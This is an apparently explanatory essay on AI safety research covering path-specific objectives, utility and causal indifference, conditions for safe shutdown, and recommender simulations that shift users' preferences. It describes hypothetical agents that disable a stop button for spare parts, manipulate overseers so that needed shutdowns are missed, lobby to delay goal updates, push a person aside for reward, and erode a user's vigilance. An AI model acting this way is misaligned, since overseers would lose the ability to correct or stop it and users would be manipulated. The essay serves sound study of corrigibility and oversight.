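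Holtman uses a dice game to distinguish two uses of a model. Suppose the score in the model is the sum of the two dice, and someone throws two ones and records a score of 12. This result refutes the model if it is a theory about the game, but if it is a specification of how people should play, the player has made a mistake and the model doesn't need to change. A planning world is a specification, so the agent can collect any amount of evidence that real people differ from it and still have no reason to change its plan.

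Planning this way can cause harm, as a constructed example shows. An assistant prepares reports and presents each one with a confident summary, and the user checks the reports for errors. The designers worry that the assistant might benefit from a less watchful user, so they treat the user's watchfulness as a delicate state and have the assistant plan as if it were still at its original level, at which the user catches 90% of errors. But the confident summaries have made the user less careful, and the user now catches only 40%.

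The assistant can use a fast method or a careful one. The fast method produces an error 20% of the time. It is worth 10 if no error gets past the user and −50 if one does. The careful method is worth 6 whatever the user does.

In the assistant's plan, the user misses one error in ten, so an error gets through in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of reports. The fast method is then worth

$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 50 = 8.8,$$

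which is more than 6, so the assistant uses it. The real user misses six errors in ten, so an error gets through in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of reports, and the real value is

$$0.88 \times 10 - 0.12 \times 50 = 2.8.$$

Over a thousand reports, the assistant expects the user to miss 20 errors, but the user misses 120. Even if the assistant records every one, its objective still scores each method as if the user caught 90% of errors. It therefore keeps choosing the fast method and loses 3.2 per report compared with the careful one. An ordinary agent that knew the true catch rate would switch to the careful method once the user caught fewer than two-thirds of errors.

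This kind of protection normally loses some reward. When a path-specific recommender passes up clicks that it could get only by changing someone's tastes, the user benefits. Here, though, the user gets worse reports and is no more watchful than before. The assistant also gained nothing from a careless user, since each missed error reduces its reward by 50. By protecting watchfulness, the designers removed the assistant's reason to work more carefully for someone who had stopped checking.

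The opposite error is also possible. If the user had become more watchful over time and the fast method were riskier, the assistant might stick to the careful method after the fast one had become better. That would waste effort but probably do less harm.

### The person in the river

In the barging problem, the long way to the ice-cream earns 1, and the short way earns 10, but only if the person blocking it is in the river. Barging itself earns 0. Farquhar and colleagues compare agents by their actual return and by a corrected return, which subtracts 11 for barging. They use the corrected return only as a check, because the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

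| Agent | What it does | Actual return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | usually takes the long way, but takes the short way if it has knocked the person in by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gives up 9 points of actual return and gets the best corrected return. When some of its actions are random, its actual return rises to 1.43, because it occasionally barges by accident and then collects the 10 points. The return in its planning model is still 1, because in that model the person never leaves the path. The corrected return falls only to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues note that a less flexible agent, which kept to the long way after an accident, would score lower because it would take the penalty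 for barging and gain nothing from it.

This flexibility depends on when the agent updates its baseline. To take the short way after an accident, it has to observe that the person is now in the river and use that position in its next plan. An agent that kept "on the path" as its baseline would still value the short way at 0, and would take the long way even though nobody was blocking the short one.

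In a constructed variant of the problem, the agent can take up to two actions, and barging earns the agent a reward of 0.5, perhaps because it saves a moment of waiting. The agent updates its baseline before each action.

1. Before the first action the person is on the path, so the plan keeps them there. Taking the long way at once is worth 1. Barging and then taking the long way is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Barging and then taking the short way is worth only 0.5, because in the plan the person is still in the way.
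2. The agent chooses the plan worth 1.5 and barges. It gets 0.5, and the person falls into the river.
3. Before the second action, the agent observes where the person is and takes this as its new baseline. The long way is still worth 1, but the short way is now worth 10.
4. The agent takes the short way and finishes with 10.5.

An ordinary agent would do the same and also get 10.5. Subtracting the penalty of 11 for barging would give both agents a corrected return of −0.5. The path-specific agent had no instrumental control incentive over the person's position at either step. It pushed the person into the river to gain the 0.5 for barging, then took the short way through the gap because it was open.

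As with the outrage item's single extra click, any positive payment for barging is enough, because without one the two plans would tie.

If the agent instead kept its original baseline for both actions, it would still barge for the 0.5, but would then take the long way and finish with 1.5. Keeping the baseline stops the agent from benefiting afterwards, but doesn't save the person from the river.

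Telling the agent that updates its baseline where the person is won't be enough to make it refuse the 10. It takes the short way whether the person slipped, was pushed by a stranger, or was pushed by the agent a moment ago. To treat these cases differently, it would need a record of what caused the change and a rule for using that record.

### When to update the baseline

In Farquhar and colleagues' general recipe, each baseline starts from the state of the world at the moment of decision. In their recommender experiment, however, the fixed-state version uses the users' initial preferences. The difference matters more the longer an agent works with the same people.

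Suppose the user starts out catching 90% of the errors in the assistant's reports, and each confident summary lowers this rate by ten percentage points for the next report, until it reaches 40%. One version of the assistant always plans with the original 90%, while another updates to the user's current rate before each report.

| Report | Errors the user really catches | Real value of the fast method | Assistant with the original baseline | Assistant that updates |
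|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8.8 | fast | fast |
| 2 | 80% | 7.6 | fast | fast |
| 3 | 70% | 6.4 | fast | fast |
| 4 | 60% | 5.2 | fast | careful |
| 5 | 50% | 4.0 | fast | careful |
| 6 | 40% | 2.8 | fast | careful |

The assistant with the original baseline expects 8.8 from every report, or 52.8 in total, but gets 34.8. It would have got 36 by using the careful method throughout. The assistant that updates gets 40.8, because it switches methods when the user's checking becomes too unreliable.

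But both leave the user catching 40% of errors. Suppose plain summaries would have kept the user at 90%, but scored 0.1 less per report because users like them slightly less. Plain summaries with the fast method would have been worth 8.7 each time, or 52.2 over the six reports. Neither assistant would ever write one, because in every plan the user's watchfulness is the same whichever summary the assistant chooses, so giving up the 0.1 appears to gain nothing. An assistant with an updated baseline knows how watchful the user has become, but still has no reason to prevent the next decline.

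Updating also makes the agent treat every past change as normal. When the assistant prepares its sixth report, it plans for a user who catches 40% of errors, and its objective doesn't refer to the earlier 90%. If a change in people happens to help the agent, updating lets it benefit from that change, as in the barging variant or with the outrage item, whose lead grew after the first shift in tastes. No single plan includes a gain from changing the user, but over a series of plans the agent can get the same gains as one that intended the change.

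To keep updating, the designers also have to keep measuring the delicate state, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe. If the designers measure the state from clicks, the measurement will also reflect the recommender's influence on those clicks.

A baseline fixed at the start avoids some of this. The designers measure once, and the agent never gains from a change in the person, whatever caused it. But the plan becomes less accurate over time. Suppose 2% of a user's interests change each month for ordinary reasons, such as a new job or a new baby. A record from the first day will still match about 78% of those interests after a year, and about 30% after five years. A recommender using it would offer a thirty-year-old much of what they liked at twenty-five. A fixed baseline excludes the software's effects on people, but it also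 excludes what they have learned and decided for themselves.

Designers could try to separate the two by simulating, as a baseline, how the person would have developed without the agent's influence. The simulated person can age along with the real one. But nobody has lived the simulated life, so designers can't check the simulation against a real person, and small errors can accumulate for years. If they restart the simulation from the real person at each decision, they limit these errors but bring past influence back into the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues favour restarting. They attribute an earlier method's poor performance over many steps to its comparison worlds, which drifted away from the agent's actual situation.

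How often to update the baseline therefore depends on which error would do more harm. For an assistant whose mistakes are dangerous when the user misses them, an old baseline may be the greater risk, because the assistant will keep relying on checks that no longer happen. For a recommender that can do better by narrowing people's tastes, frequent updates may be worse. A designer could keep both the original record and the current one to see how much the person had changed, but comparing them would not show how much of that change the agent had caused.

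## Does indifference keep a human overseer able to judge?

The same gap appears in research on designing AI systems that people can switch off. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can usually achieve more of the goal by staying on. It might disable the switch or persuade the person in charge not to use it. Designers want the system to follow that person's command without influencing what the command is, much as they want a recommender to respond to its users' preferences without changing them.

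Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. It also stays correctable as it changes, so it builds other agents only if they are corrigible too. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, found that no algorithm proposed up to then met the whole description.

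### Compensation for being switched off

The first of these algorithms was utility indifference. It adjusts the reward so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown command. Let H be 0 if the overseer commands a shutdown and 1 if not. The agent has a normal reward, R<sup>N</sup>, for its task and another, R<sup>S</sup>, for shutting down properly. If the command comes, the agent receives R<sup>S</sup> plus a compensation

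$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0].$$

Suppose the agent expects 10 from working undisturbed and 1 from shutting down. Without compensation, it would lose 9 if commanded to shut down, so it would give up anything less than 9 to prevent the command. With a bonus of 20 for being shut down, it would try to provoke the command instead. With compensation of f = 9, it expects 10 whether or not the command comes. Once the command has arrived, f stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent still does better by shutting down and collecting the 1.

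If p is the probability that no command comes, the agent's expected total is

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] + (1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0] + f\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1].$$

The probability p and R<sup>S</sup> have both cancelled out. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing p, but until the command arrives, it also plans as if the command will never come.

This is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call "effective disbelief", but the agent doesn't need a false belief to act this way. If an agent gets the same reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it bets, then its bet only matters when the coin lands tails. It will therefore bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would. In the same way, an agent can know that a shutdown command is likely and still plan as if none were coming.

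*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and whose goals people can change through an input terminal. The agent starts out making petrol cars, and after its sixth step people switch it to electric ones. When it can spend that sixth step building extra machinery for petrol cars, it does so and never uses the machinery. In another run, it skips the maintenance that its electric-car machinery needs, and the factory falls idle soon after the switch.

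Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". He compares it to a government office that keeps granting subsidies under the old rules until the new ones take effect. He thinks such blindness can help keep people in control, though he adds a penalty to make the agent do the maintenance.

### A switch worth more as spare parts

The same indifference explains the limitations of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues conceded. As Carey and Everitt summarize them, the agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown, to make sure it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid building other agents that nobody can shut down. Holtman lists the related worry that an agent might take its stop button apart for spare parts.

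Suppose the receiver for a robot's stop command contains a battery that would raise the robot's expected reward from 10 to 10.1. The robot plans as if no stop command will come, so it places no value on a working receiver and takes the battery. Its overseers can then no longer stop it. The robot took the battery for a small gain in reward, like the extra click from the outrage item, and gains nothing from the overseers' loss of control.

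A later method, causal indifference, deals with part of this problem. The agent looks for the policy that scores best across two imagined worlds, one where the command is absent and one where it arrives:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

Since the agent can't change how much each world counts, it still has no incentive to influence the command. Carey and Everitt point out that this is a path-specific objective, which cuts the path from the agent's earlier action to H. Unlike utility indifference, this objective makes the agent prepare for a shutdown. If failing to shut down carries a penalty of 100, the battery is no longer worth taking. For the same reason, the agent avoids building other agents that it couldn't stop.

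But the score doesn't depend on whether the overseer had good grounds for the command. Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the overseer properly. The agent is ready for either instruction and has no reason to help the overseer choose the right one.

### Obedience, caution and vigilance

Carey and Everitt propose three conditions for safe shutdown. Let U be the human's utility, where 0 is neutral, and let S be 0 if the system and any agents it built have shut down.

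- Obedience: if the human commands a shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human commands a shutdown whenever the information they have makes it better, in expected utility, than letting the system continue.
- Caution: shutting the system down would leave the human at or above the neutral level on average, so the expected value of U under S = 0 is at least 0.

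Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never switch it off.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When the human's information favours shutdown, vigilance ensures that they command it and obedience ensures that it happens. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give them an expected utility of at least 0.

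These conditions concern the agent's behaviour and its results, whereas Soares and colleagues' definition also concerns what the agent attempts. Carey and Everitt consider this an advantage because people can test behaviour without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximizes a utility function. Vigilance therefore also covers side effects, and the condition fails if the agent's work makes the overseer miss a needed shutdown, whatever the agent's motive.

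Vigilance still allows the agent to change a person's mood, preferences or instructions on other matters, provided the agent does enough good that letting it continue remains the right choice. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power.

An agent that shuts down at the right times can still do worse for its overseer than shutdown would if the overseer's values change. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what they ask. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it can work out what the user really wants. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would give them a utility of −1, while shutting down would give them 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it keeps doing at least as well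 as shutdown through every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves vigilance intact.

### An obedient agent that manipulates

Utility indifference can satisfy obedience and still fail on vigilance, as Carey and Everitt show with a small example. The agent first decides whether to manipulate its overseer and later whether to shut down. The overseer is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. An overseer who hasn't been manipulated always asks for what they want, but a manipulated overseer who wants a shutdown fails to ask for it half the time.

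Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, sets out the agent's rewards. If no command comes, the agent gets

$$R_1 = \gamma d_1 + s,$$

where d₁ is 1 if it manipulated the overseer, s is 1 if it keeps running, and γ is some positive amount. If a command does come, the agent loses reward by continuing to run.

Before any shutdown command, a utility-indifferent agent plans as if none will come. Running then gives it a utility of 1 and manipulating the overseer adds γ, so it manipulates. If a command comes anyway, it shuts down. But in a quarter of all cases, the overseer wants a shutdown and doesn't ask for one, so the agent keeps running and the overseer gets a utility of −4. Causal indifference leads to the same policy, because manipulation adds γ in the imagined world without a command and doesn't lower the agent's utility in the one with a command.

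Carey and Everitt calculate that the human's expected utility is −1/4, worse than the 0 they would get by shutting the system down. The example's printed formulas don't reproduce this figure, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The bad cases have a utility of −4 and occur a quarter of the time, so they contribute −1 to the expected utility. The human wants the system to continue half the time, so the policy is worse than shutdown if continuing is worth less than 2 to them in those cases. If −1/4 is correct, continuing is worth 1.5, and the human would have got 0.75 from the same agent without the manipulation.

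Here, the agent earns γ for the manipulative act itself, and would earn just as much if the act had no influence on the overseer's command. That influence is a side effect. For example, a chatbot might earn γ because people enjoy its flattery, which also makes them reluctant to end the conversation.

The compensation is already right, since it leaves the agent indifferent to the command. Any other compensation that did the same would not help, because the agent would still earn γ. If the agent had manipulated the overseer to avoid the command, that would have meant the designers had set the compensation wrongly, and they could correct it.

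Indifference does protect the overseer when manipulation directly lowers the agent's reward. Suppose γ can be negative, and a command cuts the power so that the agent can't disobey. An ordinary agent that maximizes R₁ keeps running half the time if it leaves the overseer alone, and three-quarters of the time if it manipulates them. It therefore manipulates whenever γ is above −1/4, accepting a loss of up to 1/4. An indifferent agent manipulates only when γ is above 0, so indifference prevents manipulation when γ is between −1/4 and 0, but not when γ is positive.

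Carey and Everitt also prove that both kinds of indifference produce safe shutdown under certain assumptions, one of which is that the policies an indifferent agent prefers will leave the human vigilant. The proofs therefore don't rule out that such an agent could damage the overseer's judgement as a side effect.

### A factory that still lobbies

An agent can also meet a formal definition of indifference and still have a motive to influence people. Holtman proves that his agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from its input terminal, provided the designers suitably isolate those signals from the rest of the world. He then tests the agent in two versions of the car factory.

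In the first version, the agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the people update its goals so that each petrol car gives it a reward of -2. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the update. An agent without compensation lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the people never make the update. Holtman's compensated agent never lobbies, no matter how effective lobbying would be.

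The second version lets the people respond to disobedience. If they update the agent's goals and it goes on making petrol cars, they conclude that something has broken, and after about three steps they disable the petrol-car machinery by force. The compensated agent obeys the update, so they never need to disable anything. But its compensation depends on what it would have earned in an imagined future where it ignored the update, and in that future the people do disable the machinery.

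The imagined agent makes petrol cars for three steps at 20 a step, then electric cars at 10. If the real agent delays the update by one step, it also delays the imagined attack by one step, which adds 10 to its total before discounting. A step of lobbying subtracts only 2. In the simulations, the agent lobbied when each lobbying action delayed the update by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step. It didn't lobby at 0.3 or below, because the delay was too short to be worthwhile. It also didn't lobby at 1 or above, because the imagined agent could then hold off the attack by lobbying, so delaying the real update gained nothing.

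The agent lobbies because it earns more reward when the people decide later. Holtman's proof still holds, because it covers only the signals inside the agent's computer. The agent can still gain by influencing what the people know and expect, which is part of the outside world. The factory agent therefore has an incentive that its designers overlooked, while the flattering chatbot influences the command without any incentive to do so. Better compensation might remove the factory agent's incentive, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from influencing the command.

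Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappeared when the agent was most powerful, but he is unsure whether designers could ever fully suppress it in real life. The result also depends on the fact that, in this toy world, a powerful enough lobbyist can talk people out of defending themselves.

### One safeguard among several

Holtman intended indifference as one safety layer among several. This approach comes from the engineering of physical systems, where designers combine independent layers that fail in different ways. He accepts the gaps that indifference leaves because nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation. Designers could still add sensors that detect particular acts, such as a robot restraining someone who is walking towards the input terminal.

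Indifference can also make other safeguards more effective. An agent that could earn a vast reward by getting people to upload a more generous goal would have a strong motive to find loopholes in any penalty for manipulating them. An indifferent agent has much less reason to look for such loopholes. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that indifference would persist even if the agent became much more capable than the people controlling it, and that designers can use it without fully understanding the agent's reward.

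This is a good defence of indifference, but it works less well when another layer is a person whom the agent affects every day. Suppose an indifferent agent does something harmful in 10% of its tasks, and its overseer misses 10% of these. If the failures are independent, harm gets through in 1% of tasks. But if working with the agent has made the overseer careless, like the user who read too many confident summaries, they might miss 60%. Harm then gets through in 6% of tasks, although the agent is as indifferent as before. Designers who rely on several layers therefore have to keep testing the overseer as well as the agent, perhaps by planting known errors in the agent's reports.

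Carey and Everitt suggest other ways to support vigilance. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, designers could train the agent to describe its plan's consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. Carey and Everitt also list indifference as a way to remove the incentive to lie.

### Keeping the overseer informed

Even a vigilant overseer may know very little, because vigilance only requires a good decision given the information they have. Suppose an assistant's plan has a 90% chance of being worth 5 to the user and a 10% chance of being worth −20. A user who can't tell whether the plan is bad expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, so they are right to let it continue. If the assistant warned them about the bad plans, they could stop those and expect 4.5. The user is vigilant in both cases, so the assistant can meet a vigilance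 requirement without giving the warning.

Carey and Everitt do offer an algorithm that maximizes the task reward using only policies that meet all three of their conditions. But checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function, and they acknowledge that designers who had it could just tell the agent to maximize it. Path-specific objectives were supposed to spare designers from specifying functions like this.

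*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly objects that work on shutdown using causal influence diagrams has limited practical use because it needs an explicit account of human utility. It also criticizes utility indifference for failing to ensure honesty or that any agents the system creates inherit its safeguards. Nayebi (2026), who restates Soares and colleagues' requirements as five conditions, likewise presents corrigibility as a target that doesn't require designers to specify all of human value.

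A separate honesty requirement would solve part of the problem, since an indifferent agent may still mislead people when doing so happens to serve its goals. But the confident summaries that made the user careless could all have been true, and an honest agent might also say nothing about a risk that nobody asked about. The agent would also need a duty to tell the overseer what they need to know to be able to judge.

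It is hard to reward an agent for fulfilling such a duty without undoing the indifference. If designers reward it for giving the overseer accurate beliefs, they give it an instrumental control incentive over those beliefs. For example, if they measure the beliefs with a weekly quiz, the agent can gain by teaching the overseer only the answers. Designers could instead reward the agent for accurate and complete reports, regardless of what the overseer concludes from them. The agent would then have no incentive to influence the overseer's judgement, but it would also have no reason to care whether the overseer understood or even read the reports.

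## What did the recommender simulations show?

Farquhar and colleagues used simulations to study what happens when a system learns from its users over thousands of recommendations. Hand-worked examples can't show this, though they can show that a side effect is possible. They took their simulated users from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which starts from the fact that a recommender can improve its click predictions by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or driving some of them away.

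Krueger and colleagues call the second way "auto-induced distributional shift", because the algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. They don't think such shifts are always bad. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false, because drivers hear it and brake. But they regard the shift in news recommendation as a form of cheating, because the system changes the task instead of solving it.

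### A simulated news site

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often it visits, and a list of interests, one for each type of article. Every step goes as follows:

1. The simulation draws a user type at random, with loyal types more likely to come up.
2. The recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top.
3. The user clicks on an article, most often one of a type that interests them.
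4. The user type's loyalty and interests change in response to the top article.

Write g for loyalty, W for interest, x for the user type and a for the type of article at the top. The last step is then

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,a}, \qquad W_{x,a} \leftarrow W_{x,a} + 0.003.$$

The simulation then rescales the user type's interests so that their squares add up to 1. A gain for one type of article is therefore a loss for the others. Interest in the top article's type rises whether or not the user clicked on the article. Krueger and colleagues based this rule on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before.

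The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click. This training adjusts the network only to improve its current predictions, so it doesn't reward making users more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, it replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A recommender whose users have become predictable is more likely to be copied, even though the measure of success is still accuracy.

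Over 20 trials, this selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. A single user type had typically taken over the site after a few hundred steps. Recommenders that were more than 60% accurate had changed their users more under selection than equally accurate ones had without it. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders under selection had changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the shift.

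Commercial recommenders may face similar selection without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that companies repeatedly retrain and tune systems built to optimize short-term measures, and warns that they may be selecting for long-term manipulation if they keep the versions that earn the most.

### Moving recommenders between users

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each recommender moves to a different copy of the users at every step, so if it makes its users more predictable, another recommender benefits.

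The first test was a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. Every round also subtracts ½, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. The training counts only the present round's reward, so the agent should learn to defect. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did. Under population-based training with large populations, many learned to cooperate, because selection favoured agents whose earlier cooperation had raised their rewards.

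With context swapping, a cooperating agent still loses the ½, but the agent that takes its place gets the 1. Cooperating therefore no longer helps an agent outscore its rivals, and cooperation fell nearly to its level under ordinary training. In small populations with very frequent selection, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The problem also arose without selection. When Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning with no selection and no weight on future rewards, the agent still mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are high, so it attributes the benefit of the previous action to the present one. This happened only when they started the agent in a particular way, but it shows that an objective that ignores future rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

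On the news site, context swapping had little effect on how fast or how far users changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the users become different, so a good recommendation in one copy may be bad in another.

### Scoring recommenders on imagined tastes

Farquhar and colleagues kept the ten user types, ten article types and 20 copies of the environment. They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps, made ten recommendations at each step for speed, and repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds. In their version, W is the probability that a user clicks on a recommended article, each click earns a reward of 1, and clicks increase loyalty. They treated the users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate.

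Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective only at the selection stage, every ten steps. There they scored the recommenders using imagined user interests in place of the real ones. The imagined interests differed across their three baselines: the users' starting interests (fixed state), random articles (policy baseline) and slow growth in each user type's favourite (state baseline). Between selections, the networks kept learning by gradient descent as before.

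All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead, but none stopped it. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. The paper shows the drift only as curves, so it gives no exact percentage for how much the objective prevented.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a recommender that chose articles at random and learned nothing. Its users' interests drifted too, even though such a system could have no incentives.

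Context swapping was meant to reduce drift, and at first it did, because changing users at every step slowed learning. Later it worked as a regularizer, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. This made the recommendations more accurate, which eventually caused users to drift more than they would have without swapping.

### How accuracy changes tastes

An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, and in this simulation whatever people see becomes more attractive to them. The table shows how far the preferences of a constructed user type drift after 500 of the simulation's updates under different recommenders. This user type starts with a 60% chance of clicking on its favourite type of article and about a 27% chance for each of the other nine. Drift is the cosine distance that both papers use, which is 0 if the balance of interests hasn't changed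 and 1 if the old and new interests have nothing in common.

| What the recommender shows | Click rate with original interests | Click rate after 500 articles | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite | 60% | 98% | 0.24 |
| Always one of the others | 27% | 94% | 0.43 |
| Articles at random | 30% | 31% | about 0.01 |

Showing users of this type their favourite type of article changes their preferences far more than showing them articles at random. The random recommender spreads its small effects over ten types of article, while the accurate one shifts preferences in the same direction every time. That shift also makes the next prediction easier, so the recommender becomes more accurate and changes preferences further.

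The table also suggests why the path-specific objective slowed drift without ending it. Ordinary selection compares click rates under the users' present interests. The first two recommenders score 98% and 94%, so close that chance could determine which one is selected over a few clicks. The second gets its 94% by getting people to like something they had little interest in. Its score falls to 27% when measured against their original interests, so selection clearly favours the recommender that showed people their favourite. That reduces the drift from 0.43 to 0.24.

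But the fixed-state score also ranks the favourite-only recommender well above the random one, which barely changed anyone's preferences. The score includes only the 60% for the favourite-only recommender and the 30% for the random one. The favourite-only recommender served the user's original interests, but it also narrowed them until almost every click went to one type of article.

Under the new scoring, the recommenders still changed users' preferences more than the random recommender did, because they had learned to recommend well. If they had caused this drift only because selection rewarded it, the new scoring should have reduced it to roughly the random recommender's level.

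### A rule chosen in advance

Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to become more interested in whatever they see. They emphasize that this drift happens "by construction" and call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality. They built it to test whether selection makes drift worse, and found that it did only when the user types started out roughly equal in number and loyalty changed faster than interests.

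Farquhar and colleagues used the same rule, so their experiment shows that a system can keep changing people's preferences after its designers remove the incentive, but not how often this happens on real sites or how large the change would be. A different rule could even reverse the direction of the change. If repetition bored people, an accurate recommender would make them tire of each favourite in turn and leave them with broader tastes.

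Less drift also doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome for the users. Farquhar and colleagues could check their agent against a corrected return in the barging problem, but they offer no such check for the recommender because, as designers, they don't really know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which simulated users with a rule for preference change taken from earlier research on preference formation. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot. A short-sighted recommender, which had nothing to gain from future changes, pushed them towards the same spot, though less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. Drift without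 a long-term incentive therefore also occurs under a different rule from the one in the news site simulation, but in both cases the researchers chose how users would respond.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) warns that shortening a system's planning horizon can also give it new reasons to influence people, although a shorter horizon sometimes protects them. In one hypothetical example, a man called Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 until it converts him and at +100 afterwards. A system that plans more than two steps ahead gains by converting him, so a shorter horizon removes that incentive.

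### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the path-specific experiment since 2022, with other simulated users or real ones. Recent work tests parts of the question separately.

Two mathematical models from 2025 let users respond to what the recommender does to them. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the system recommends a fixed opinion u₀ to a user whose innate opinion is x₀. A user who keeps clicking at the same rate ends up, on average, at

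$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0,$$

where η is the weight of the innate opinion. If η is 0.7, the user moves 30% of the way to the recommended opinion and stops there. A user who gradually clicks less returns to x₀. The fixed recommendation moves opinions although it doesn't optimize anything, as the random recommender did on the news site. But here the innate opinion keeps pulling the user back, whereas the news site's users have no such anchor and can lose their original interests almost entirely.

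*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) extends this kind of model to a social network. If everyone else stays passive, a user who clicks less as their opinion drifts can limit the change better than one who clicks at a fixed rate. How much people change therefore depends on whether they notice the drift and mind it, which neither version of the news site takes into account.

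Other researchers have replaced hand-written rules with language models that play the users. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 such agents browse a film site that recommended only action and horror, and asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. The agents came to rate action and horror more highly, most clearly after 20 pages, and tended to give lower ratings to very different genres. The recommender followed a fixed restriction and had no incentive to change anyone's taste. However, a language model may respond this way because its training text describes people who do, and the paper calls for further validation on other data.

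*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a base profile drawn from a real person's history and a second profile that changes as recommendations arrive. This provides an anchor that the news site lacked. The study examines a newer kind of recommender and does not compare objectives with and without an incentive to change people.

Experiments that alter the incentive in training have measured things other than preference change. *MONA* removes an agent's incentive to set up rewards for later steps, but it targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. *RLHS* (2025) comes closer because it includes a study with real people. It compared a chatbot trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that took some of the later consequences into account. People evaluated both in a marketplace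 setting. The first chatbot averaged 3.74 for immediate satisfaction, slightly more than the second, but its ratings dropped sharply once people learned the outcomes. The second averaged 3.71 even in hindsight. Participants judged how well the chatbot had served them, but the study didn't measure whether using it had changed what they wanted.

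## How stable are human preferences under influence that is not aimed at them?

The simulated users' preferences changed because researchers had programmed them to change. Whether a path-specific objective protects real people depends on how they respond to its side effects.

Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if it is "robust against unmotivated action", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if that state is also stable. Several older methods, such as rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of its users' tastes, also depend on stability, although their designers hadn't acknowledged it.

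### A puzzle box

Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box. Pressing the right spots will open it easily, but fumbling with it at random, or even using it as a mallet, will not.

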